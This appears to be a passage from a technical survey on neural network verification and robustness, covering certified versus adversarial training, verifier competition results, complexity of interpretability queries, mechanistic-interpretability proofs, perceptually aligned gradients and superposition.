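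The last step made the digit network easier to verify but not more robust. The verifier finished on more images, but accuracy under attack was 95.12% before the penalty and 95.13% after. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, for changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, the penalty raised the share of images with a proof from 7% to 20% but lowered accuracy under attack from 31% to 27% and accuracy on clean images from 51% to 40%.

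Adversarial training helps the verifier a little. If an attacker can move each input of a linear model by up to ε, the output can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against the attacker therefore acts like ℓ1 regularisation, which favours sparse weights. Xiao and colleagues also saw sparser weights in adversarially trained deep networks, but the first row of the table shows how far this falls short of making them easy to verify.

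A network can also become harder to verify without any change in what it computes. ReluSplitter, a tool that supplied one set of tasks for VNN-COMP 2026, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided neurons. The two networks are equally robust and equally fair and have the same sufficient explanations, because these properties depend only on which output the model gives for each input. Verifiability also depends on how the weights produce those outputs. A bank could therefore make its model harder for an auditor to check without changing any of the model's decisions.

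### Certified training and its price

Certified training builds the verifier's bounds into the training itself. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst input that an attack happens to find, which may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training uses the loss on the worst output that the bounds allow, which may be higher:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds

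The bounds usually come from interval propagation, the crudest of the methods above. Training with tighter bounds tends to produce worse networks, because the loss then changes less smoothly as the weights change (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

The two-neuron network shows why this reduces accuracy. Its interval bound was 2, although its true maximum was 1. Training could bring the bound below 1.25 by shrinking the weight on h1 from 1 to under 0.625. The output at x = 3 would then also be below 0.625, even if the target in the data were 1. The original network already met the requirement, so it would fit the data less well only to satisfy a loose bound.

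More recent methods soften this by mixing the two losses. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises α times the loss from the bounds plus 1 − α times the loss under attack. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier tries to prove what the interval bounds could not. De Palma compared networks from this family with adversarially trained networks of the same design, allowing the verifier up to ten minutes per image:

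| Data and largest change per pixel | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

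The last column covers only the first 500 test images because verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so much computation. These networks do better than the certified ones on clean images and under attack, but the verifier can confirm almost none of their robustness. They may still be robust. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller changes, the adversarially trained network could be robust on anywhere from about 1% to 73% of images, while the range for the certified one is roughly 64% to 71%. Certified training therefore lowers performance somewhat but lets us measure the network's robustness more precisely.

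De Palma trained each certified network in the table to imitate its adversarially trained counterpart's activations just before the last layer, while the certified loss kept the bounds tight. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller changes, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy (the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly despite any permitted change) from 63.5% to 64.4%. With the larger changes, it raised clean accuracy by about a point but barely improved robustness. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in that setting.

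The field has also made less progress than its publications suggested. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared four methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, instead of at one setting each. With systematic tuning, an older method called CROWN-IBP had nearly six points more clean accuracy than the best published result on CIFAR-10 with the smaller changes. With the larger changes, all four methods, including plain interval training, offered some of the best available trade-offs, so years of newer methods had brought only marginal gains. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tuned on the test images. Tuning on separate images gave worse results every time, so published accuracies are probably too high.

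### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 30 sets of tasks, up from seven tools and 25 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

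A 94% success rate is weak evidence about networks in general use, because the people who propose the tasks choose ones that are neither trivial nor impossible for current tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then computes bounds without branching, still settled 1,551 tasks, so almost half needed no branching.

The results do show that verifiers can now handle networks larger than the few thousand units that Vidal and Ferry gave as the limit for exact methods. The main track included 400 tasks on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN left only 209 tasks unsettled in the whole track, so it must have settled at least 191 of these 400. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify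 because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation. One set of tasks used two image transformers with about 70,000 parameters each and allowed each pixel to change by only one brightness level.

A verifier can run out of time even on networks built for verification. In preparing tasks for the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks from certified training, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller changes, the standard network had 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% timeouts, while a wider version had 60.3% and 14.3%. These results don't show which network is more robust, because if all the undecided images turned out to be safe, the wider one would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

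Verifiers can also give wrong results. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one wrong result or a "counterexample" without valid evidence. The winner had one such case and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the computer running the network rounds its numbers. An input very close to the decision boundary may therefore be a counterexample in exact arithmetic but not on the computer, or the reverse. The organisers hope eventually to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

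### Whether readable models are the verifiable ones

Sparse weights and neurons with a fixed sign make a network simpler, which suggests that explainable models might generally be the verifiable ones. One way to test this is to compare how much computation the same question takes for different kinds of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proposed this as a measure of interpretability. The answer may be yes or no, such as whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the prediction, or a count, such as how many settings of the other features would change the prediction, as *Hard to Explain* (2024) describes. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extended the comparison to ensembles, which combine many models by voting.

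| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Ensemble of trees | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to flip the prediction? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What are the exact SHAP scores? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

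"Easy" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For coNP-complete questions, a "no" is quick to check, but a "yes" is not known to be. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed answer means solving a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete questions require counting solutions, not just finding one. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a feature attribution method that averages a feature's effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other features.

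The first row is the robustness question, with distance measured as the number of changed features. For a tree, a program can visit every leaf that gives the opposite answer, count how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach it, and keep the lowest count. For a linear model, it can rank the features by how far each could push the score towards the threshold, then change them in that order until the decision flips. In both cases, the structure that lets a person follow a decision also makes it quick to verify, so explainability and verifiability have a common cause.

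Models that are easy to read one at a time can be hard to verify when they vote. Any 3-SAT formula with c clauses can be turned into such a vote. Each clause gets a tree that checks its three variables and votes yes if the clause holds, and another c − 1 trees always vote no. The majority is yes only if all c clause trees vote yes, so finding an input that gets a yes means solving the formula. A person can read each tree in seconds, but no known method can quickly determine, for every such ensemble, whether any input gets a yes. The bank would face the same worst case if it replaced its decision tree with a random forest, which is a vote of many trees.

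Single readable models can be hard to query too. Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is easy for a decision tree, so the feature-by-feature algorithm of the previous section quickly finds a sufficient explanation, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete. For linear models, computing exact SHAP scores is hard because the weights can have many digits. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that the computation is slow only when the weights are large, so a credit scorecard that awards small whole numbers of points poses no problem. For ensembles of linear models, the computation is hard even when the weights are small.

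These results describe how the worst-case difficulty of a query grows with the size of the model. They are a good guide to what a program can find out about a large model, but don't reliably indicate what a person can understand. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) shows a smallest sufficient explanation for a handwritten digit from trees with 500 leaves, although the problem is NP-complete and nobody could take in a tree of that size as a whole. The two-neuron network at the start of this section belongs to the hardest class in the table, yet a person can verify it by hand.

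### Proofs that use an account of the mechanism

Branch and bound does not use knowledge of what each part of a network does. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse engineers a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow, might supply that knowledge. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such knowledge makes proofs shorter.

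They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention layer, which determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output, and no ReLUs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They aimed to prove a lower bound on this accuracy across all inputs, rather than a property of the inputs close to a single one.

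The mechanism is simple. The attention on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in its value, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the layer copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the attention layer have little effect. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design 102 proof strategies and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

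| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and uses no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof, in which the number of operations grows with the cube of the range of numbers, checks only simplified sequences with at most three different values: the largest, the one in last place (where the network gives its answer) and one other. Attention forms a weighted average of the contributions from the four positions, so a network that is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence is also right on the sequence itself. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the brute-force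 proof, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

The sub-cubic proofs check even fewer cases by using the rest of the account. For example, they treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly true, and assume the worst about everything this leaves out. This makes the proof another sixteen times shorter, but the proven accuracy falls by another 25 points. The size of this loss depends heavily on how the proof combines the parts left out. If two parts of the network depend on the same number, bounding each part separately lets that number take two different values at once, just as interval propagation let x be both 4 and less than 3 in the earlier example. Subtracting one part's average effect first, and bounding only the small remainder separately, doubled the proven accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

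More accurate explanations also tended to give better bounds. Among proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the single size-based pattern more closely. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the networks followed the pattern explained 41% of the variation in tightness. The tightness of a bound could therefore be used to test an explanation, because a proof based on a wrong explanation will give a weak bound.

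Gross and colleagues also report that shorter proofs leave less of the network unexplained, as measured by the number of parameters that remain free under the proof's assumptions. That number falls from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they designed the shorter proofs around the mechanism, which made some connection inevitable. The tabulated sub-cubic proofs also differ by only about a factor of two in either length or free parameters, so the evidence comes mostly from differences between the three families of proof. Tests on another 604 networks, which picked the largest number from lists of other lengths, extended the method only within the same task.

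The main obstacle to going further is that small errors with no visible structure accumulate. The network computes its attention pattern by multiplying four matrices. Replacing their product with a single simple pattern causes little error, but a shorter proof would have to simplify each matrix separately to avoid multiplying them. Each of those errors is also small, but without a reason why they should cancel, the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the proven accuracy trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small, in which case a better explanation would not help, and the problem would grow with every layer. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of bounding the worst case, but the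 result would no longer be a guarantee.

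## Adversarial training and readable gradients

Adversarial training also changes a network's input gradient, which measures how fast the predicted class's score rises as each pixel gets brighter. Displayed as a picture, the gradient is the simplest kind of saliency map, a feature attribution in which bright spots mark the pixels that matter most. For a photograph of a dog, an ordinary network's map looks like random noise, while an adversarially trained network's map shows the dog's outline. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported this in 2018 and called it an unexpected benefit of robustness, since nothing in the training objective concerns how gradients look.

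Other methods of making networks robust have the same effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) altered images step by step to raise a network's score for a chosen class. With an ordinary network, this generally produces a grainy version of the original image. With networks made robust by randomised smoothing, the altered images looked like the chosen class, as they do with adversarially trained networks.

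### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from a linear classifier, where robustness and readable gradients are nearly the same thing. Let the score be Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩, the sum of the pixels times their weights, and let its sign decide the class. The gradient is then z for every image. A change e moves the score by ⟨e, z⟩, which is at most ‖e‖·‖z‖, and it moves it by that much only if e points along z. To bring the score to zero, e needs a length of at least

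ρ(x) = |Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

The distance to the decision boundary is thus the margin divided by the length of the gradient. Since Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩, the distance also equals ‖x‖·|cos δ|, where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call ‖x‖·|cos δ| the alignment.

Two linear classifiers with weights (3, 4) and (−3, 4) give the two-pixel image x = (3, 4) scores of 25 and 7, so both classify it as positive. Each classifier's gradient is its weight vector, which has length 5, so the image is 25/5 = 5 from the first decision boundary and 7/5 = 1.4 from the second. The first classifier is more robust on this image, and its gradient is the one that looks like the image.

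A constant term b in the score loosens the link, because the distance is then at most the alignment plus |b|/‖z‖. ReLU networks behave similarly within any region where no neuron switches on or off. If g is the gradient of the gap between the two leading classes and β is the part of that gap that comes from the network's constant terms,

estimated distance ≤ |⟨x, g⟩|/‖g‖ + |β|/‖g‖

The distance is only an estimate because the boundary usually lies outside the region where the network is linear.

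Etmann and colleagues tested the link on networks made robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with seven penalty strengths. They attacked 1,000 images per network to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance also had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off.

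Within a single network, the link held only on MNIST. On ImageNet, an image's alignment had no visible correlation with its distance from the boundary, so a clear map for a photograph does not indicate that the network's prediction on it is robust.

The strength of the link depended on how close to linear the network was. In the least robust ImageNet network, the median size of the linear term ⟨x, g⟩ was about 40% of the median gap between the two classes. In the most robust one, it was almost 100%, so the penalty seems to have raised alignment both by moving the boundary farther away and by making the network more linear. On MNIST, this percentage was close to 100% at first but fell below 50% at about the point where alignment stopped rising.

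Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. A black pixel has the value zero and adds nothing to ⟨x, g⟩, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

### Which sensitivities robust training removes

Natural photographs are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Researchers picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A small change along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, for instance by lengthening a dog's ears, while a change off the surface adds something like static. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) splits the gradient into a part along the surface and a part off it. Under small random noise, the off-surface share of a network's sensitivity equals the off-surface share of its squared gradient. A network that is mostly insensitive to static therefore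 has a gradient that looks like a change to a real object.

They also suggested why robust training would produce such networks. Shrinking the gradient along the surface reduces accuracy, because the network needs some of that sensitivity to tell a dog from a cat. Training should therefore shrink the gradient off the surface first, since that doesn't reduce accuracy on real photographs.

Their experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then compared the gradients with the directions in which an image generator would change each picture to make it more typical of its class. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became more readable. Beyond some point, sensitivity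 along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less readable. Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that robust training must have these effects. They also note that where the background helps to identify the class, even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight the whole picture.

The gradients of adversarially trained networks are often sparse as well, meaning most pixels have values close to zero. This depends on the kind of attack used in training. In a linear model, training against per-pixel attacks acts like the ℓ1 penalty described earlier, on the sum of the absolute weights, while training against attacks of limited Euclidean length acts like a penalty on the weights' Euclidean length. Suppose that between two classes one pixel changes by 1 and another by 0.5, and the score has to rise by 1. The weights (1, 0) have the smallest absolute sum,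 so training against per-pixel attacks favors dropping the second pixel. The weights with the smallest Euclidean length are (0.8, 0.4), which use both pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the number of examples and neurons grow while the attack and the weight penalty shrank at matched rates. Many classifiers may have the best possible expected loss. The trained networks approach (along a subsequence) one that, among these, minimises

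average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α·[f]

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, [f] measures the function's complexity, and α is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to the attack size. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, which gave very similar results in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, much deeper networks also had sparser gradients the larger the attack in training. Training against Euclidean attacks did not increase sparsity on CIFAR-10. Since Srinivas and colleagues did find readable gradients after such training, sparse gradients and object-like gradients need separate explanations.

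### Non-robust features and the cost in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues developed further. Some patterns in images, called non-robust features, help predict the class but mean nothing to people, and tiny changes to the image can reverse them. An ordinary network uses these patterns because they improve its accuracy. A robust network can't rely on them, which makes its gradient more readable but its predictions less accurate.

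In a simple example, the class y is +1 or −1. One strong pixel equals y in 90% of images and −y in the rest. Another hundred weak pixels each equal 0.2·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak pixel is nearly useless, but the average of all hundred has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can move each pixel by 0.4 turns 0.2·y into −0.2·y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel stays at 90% with or without the attack. It is almost eight points less accurate when there is no attack, and its gradient is concentrated on one pixel rather than spread over a hundred.

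How much accuracy robust training loses depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can move each pixel by only 0.05, the average of the weak pixels is still right 93% of the time, so robust training need not discard them. Lunk and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, where accuracy fell as the training attacks got larger but stayed about as high as with ordinary training when the attacks were small.

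However, those networks already had sparser gradients. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) also reports that networks trained against weak attacks have readable gradients, with accuracy comparable to ordinary training, even though they are not highly robust. In the small model, a weak attack would leave the gradient spread over the hundred pixels. Non-robust features can therefore explain why strong robustness reduces accuracy, but some of the gain in readability must have another source, most plausibly the reduction of sensitivities that never helped prediction. Another possible explanation is superposition, which would make networks both opaque and fragile.

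Ordinary adversarial training also loses more accuracy than it has to. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, added a module that gives more weight to features correlated with the class and a penalty for representing an image and its attacked version differently. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.2% and accuracy under a 200-step attack rose from 38.6% to 44.5%. The comparison was with another robust network, so it doesn't show whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

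### Whether readable gradients make a network robust

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised large input gradients during training, which made the gradients smoother and more readable. The networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks but seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. In a pilot study with 11 people, successful attacks on these networks looked more convincing. On MNIST, people took 16% of the altered digits for the digit the attacker wanted, compared with 2% for an ordinary network. But the penalty directly limits how much a small change to the input can affect the output, so this experiment cannot show that readability itself helps.

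In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) separated the effects of gradient size and direction. They trained networks to have small gradients that point in the same direction as the saliency maps of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, these networks kept 14.3% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Accuracy was 1.9% when training used saliency maps with randomly shuffled pixels, and 2.5% when it penalised only gradient size, even though that penalty made the gradients smaller still. Direction therefore matters, but the saliency maps came from a robust network and may have passed on some of its robustness in a way unrelated to readability.

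Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided robust networks altogether. In the simplest version of their method, the gradient for each class has to point from the current image towards one arbitrary training image of that class. In the best version, the target comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns how to make noisy pictures more typical. By Bayes' rule,

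∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

so the difference between the generator's directions with and without a class label estimates the gradient that a good classifier should have. The training penalised only the angle between the gradient and its target, and never used an attacked image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of Euclidean length up to 0.5 from AutoAttack, a standard suite.

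| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
| Gradients from the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

This is the best evidence that the effect runs in both directions. On the transformer, the diffusion targets raised clean accuracy above ordinary training, probably because such a flexible network overfits a small dataset without some constraint. But the second row is hard to explain by readability. A target pointing towards an arbitrary picture of a lorry hardly describes what distinguishes a cat from a lorry, yet it gave the ResNet most of the same robustness. Such a target changes slowly from one image to the next, so a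 network that matches it also has a smoothly varying gradient, and that smoothness may explain the robustness.

Weak attacks can also make gradient training look more effective than it is. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists results for JARN, an earlier method that trains gradients to resemble the image. JARN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% under a five-step attack, 15.5% under a twenty-step attack and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Noack and colleagues used a 40-step attack, so their networks might also do worse against AutoAttack.

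### Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

A stable prediction can have an unstable explanation, because the score can stay almost level while its slope swings back and forth. Suppose the score depends on one pixel x as

f(x) = 5 + 0.01·sin(1000x)

and the network predicts "dog" whenever the score is positive. The score never leaves the range from 4.99 to 5.01. Its slope is 10·cos(1000x), which can go from 10 to −10 when x changes by about 0.003. The pixel's attribution then reverses, although neither the prediction nor the confidence has noticeably changed.

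What matters is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived a bound for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩). Its gradient is H′(⟨w, x⟩)·w, and if x moves to x′, the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ is the curvature of H. Low curvature and small weights therefore guarantee stable gradients.

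SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image. In the example, the positive and negative slopes cancel, and the average correctly shows that the pixel hardly matters on a larger scale. But suppose a thousand pixels each add such a ripple, and the ripples happen to cancel, leaving the score at 5. An attacker can bring every ripple to its lowest point by changing each pixel by at most 0.0032, which lowers the score to −5 and changes the prediction. The smoothed map would not show this vulnerability. Ross and Doshi-Velez also warned that smoothing an explanation may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels.

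Smoothing the network instead changes the behaviour that the map describes. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps after an early layer. They used three image datasets and 1,000 test images from each that all three networks classified correctly. When they added noise that didn't change the predictions, the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less than the ordinary networks' maps, and adding the filter reduced the change further.

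A second measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the network's output, got worse with adversarial training on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, it rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for plain gradients, and blurring lowered it to 11.8. On CIFAR-10, blurring made almost no difference. These increases are hard to interpret because adversarial training makes the output change less, so the ratio can rise even if the maps are no less stable than before.

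### Faithful or only pleasing

An input gradient always gives the correct slope of the score at one input. If an ordinary network's gradient map looks like static, the network really is sensitive to that kind of noise. Adversarial training produces a different network whose slope is easier for people to read, rather than correcting a faulty explanation of the original. A robust network's map is therefore little help in explaining an ordinary network that a company uses, even if both make the same predictions.

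The slope describes only very small changes, but people usually want to know which parts of a picture the network depends on. Bhusal and colleagues tested this with ROAD, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how much accuracy falls. A higher score means the network depends more on those pixels. For plain gradients, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, improved more on CIFAR-10, from 0.42 to 0.49. These comparisons are rough, because one network may lose less accuracy than another whichever pixels are removed.

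People's opinions of the maps changed far more. The same researchers showed plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a map sufficiently explained the decision. The average was 2.1 for ordinary networks, 3.0 for adversarially trained ones and 3.3 for those with blurring. Their trust in the classification rose from 2.0 to 3.1 with either kind of robust training. But the robust networks made about twice as many errors on clean images, 19.5% compared with 9.1% on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not test whether the maps helped anyone predict what a network would do or notice its mistakes.

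A map can also be more faithful despite looking worse. *Smaller is Better* (2025) compared networks that recognise traffic signs. The plain gradients of an adversarially trained ResNet looked noisy, but removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy faster for this network than for the others.

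## Superposition as a possible shared cause of opacity and fragility

Adversarial training makes a network more robust and its gradients easier to read, so a single property of ordinary networks may cause both their fragility and their opacity. One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a pattern the network has learned to detect, such as fur or a wheel. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022 and suggested that it might also make networks vulnerable to attack.

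### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and so two dimensions, but has to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

v1 = (1, 0)
v2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
v3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths a1, a2 and a3, the layer holds the sum h = a1·v1 + a2·v2 + a3·v3. The next layer can read feature 1 by projecting h onto v1, which gives

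v1·h = a1 − 0.5·a2 − 0.5·a3

The last two terms are interference. They would vanish if the directions were perpendicular, but a plane has no room for three perpendicular directions. A ReLU removes some of the interference by cutting off the negative readings:

| Features present | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
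| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer makes no mistakes when only one feature is present, so superposition works best for sparse features, meaning those absent from most inputs.

The individual neurons are hard to interpret, though, because neither corresponds to a single feature. The first neuron's activation rises for feature 1 and falls for the other two, while the second's rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3.

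Superposition could also make a network fragile. In a larger layer, a target feature might overlap by 0.1 with each of a hundred others. Normally one or two of the others are present, which adds 0.1 or 0.2 to the target's reading, and the network can subtract 0.2 to compensate. If an attacker can change the strength of every feature by up to 0.1, raising the target adds only 0.1 to its reading, but raising the hundred others adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the target were fully present. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the reading by about 0.1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that an attacker can repeat this at every layer, because the false readings of one layer are the inputs of the next.

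### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They trained 30 such networks on data in which each feature appeared in anywhere from a tenth to all of the inputs. When features were rarer, networks stored more of them per dimension, and attacks that changed an input by 10% of the average input length did more damage. The one exception was that vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

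They then tried the reverse, training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

The first experiment is confounded because making features rarer changes the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs through which an attack can pass. The second experiment avoids this problem, but adversarial training may also protect a network in other ways. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement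 of the features matters as well as their number.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation of the first network as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet18 image classifiers, one trained normally and three trained against adversarial attacks of increasing size. With 8, 16 or 32 entries per activation, the reconstructions were consistently more accurate for the more robust classifiers.

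They interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other way robust training would lower it. But activations that varied along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Representing the same features in fewer directions would make them overlap more, so interference could rise while the reconstruction error fell.

Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number from 126 to 351, although a single-step attack raised it only to 128. In earlier stages, neither attack raised it by more than about 40%. This fits the idea that attacks slightly change many features at once, but an autoencoder may need extra entries to describe any unfamiliar activation.

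### More features and more robustness

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a less tidy result. They also used sparse autoencoders but measured how evenly a network uses the dictionary. If p_i is entry i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i·ln p_i

F is 4 when four entries have equal shares of the activation, but only about 2.6 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a value of 2 means there are twice as many effective features as neurons. In 100 toy networks with a known arrangement of features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true level of superposition.

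Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised F while making the network more robust, which should not happen if robustness requires less superposition. The number of effective features rose to as much as double on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The change also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but late layers ended up with up to four times as many. The increase in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

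They concluded that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and one without it becomes robust by dropping some. Some of their data did not fit this conclusion, because in some cases weak adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training reduced it below its original level. They could not explain this pattern.

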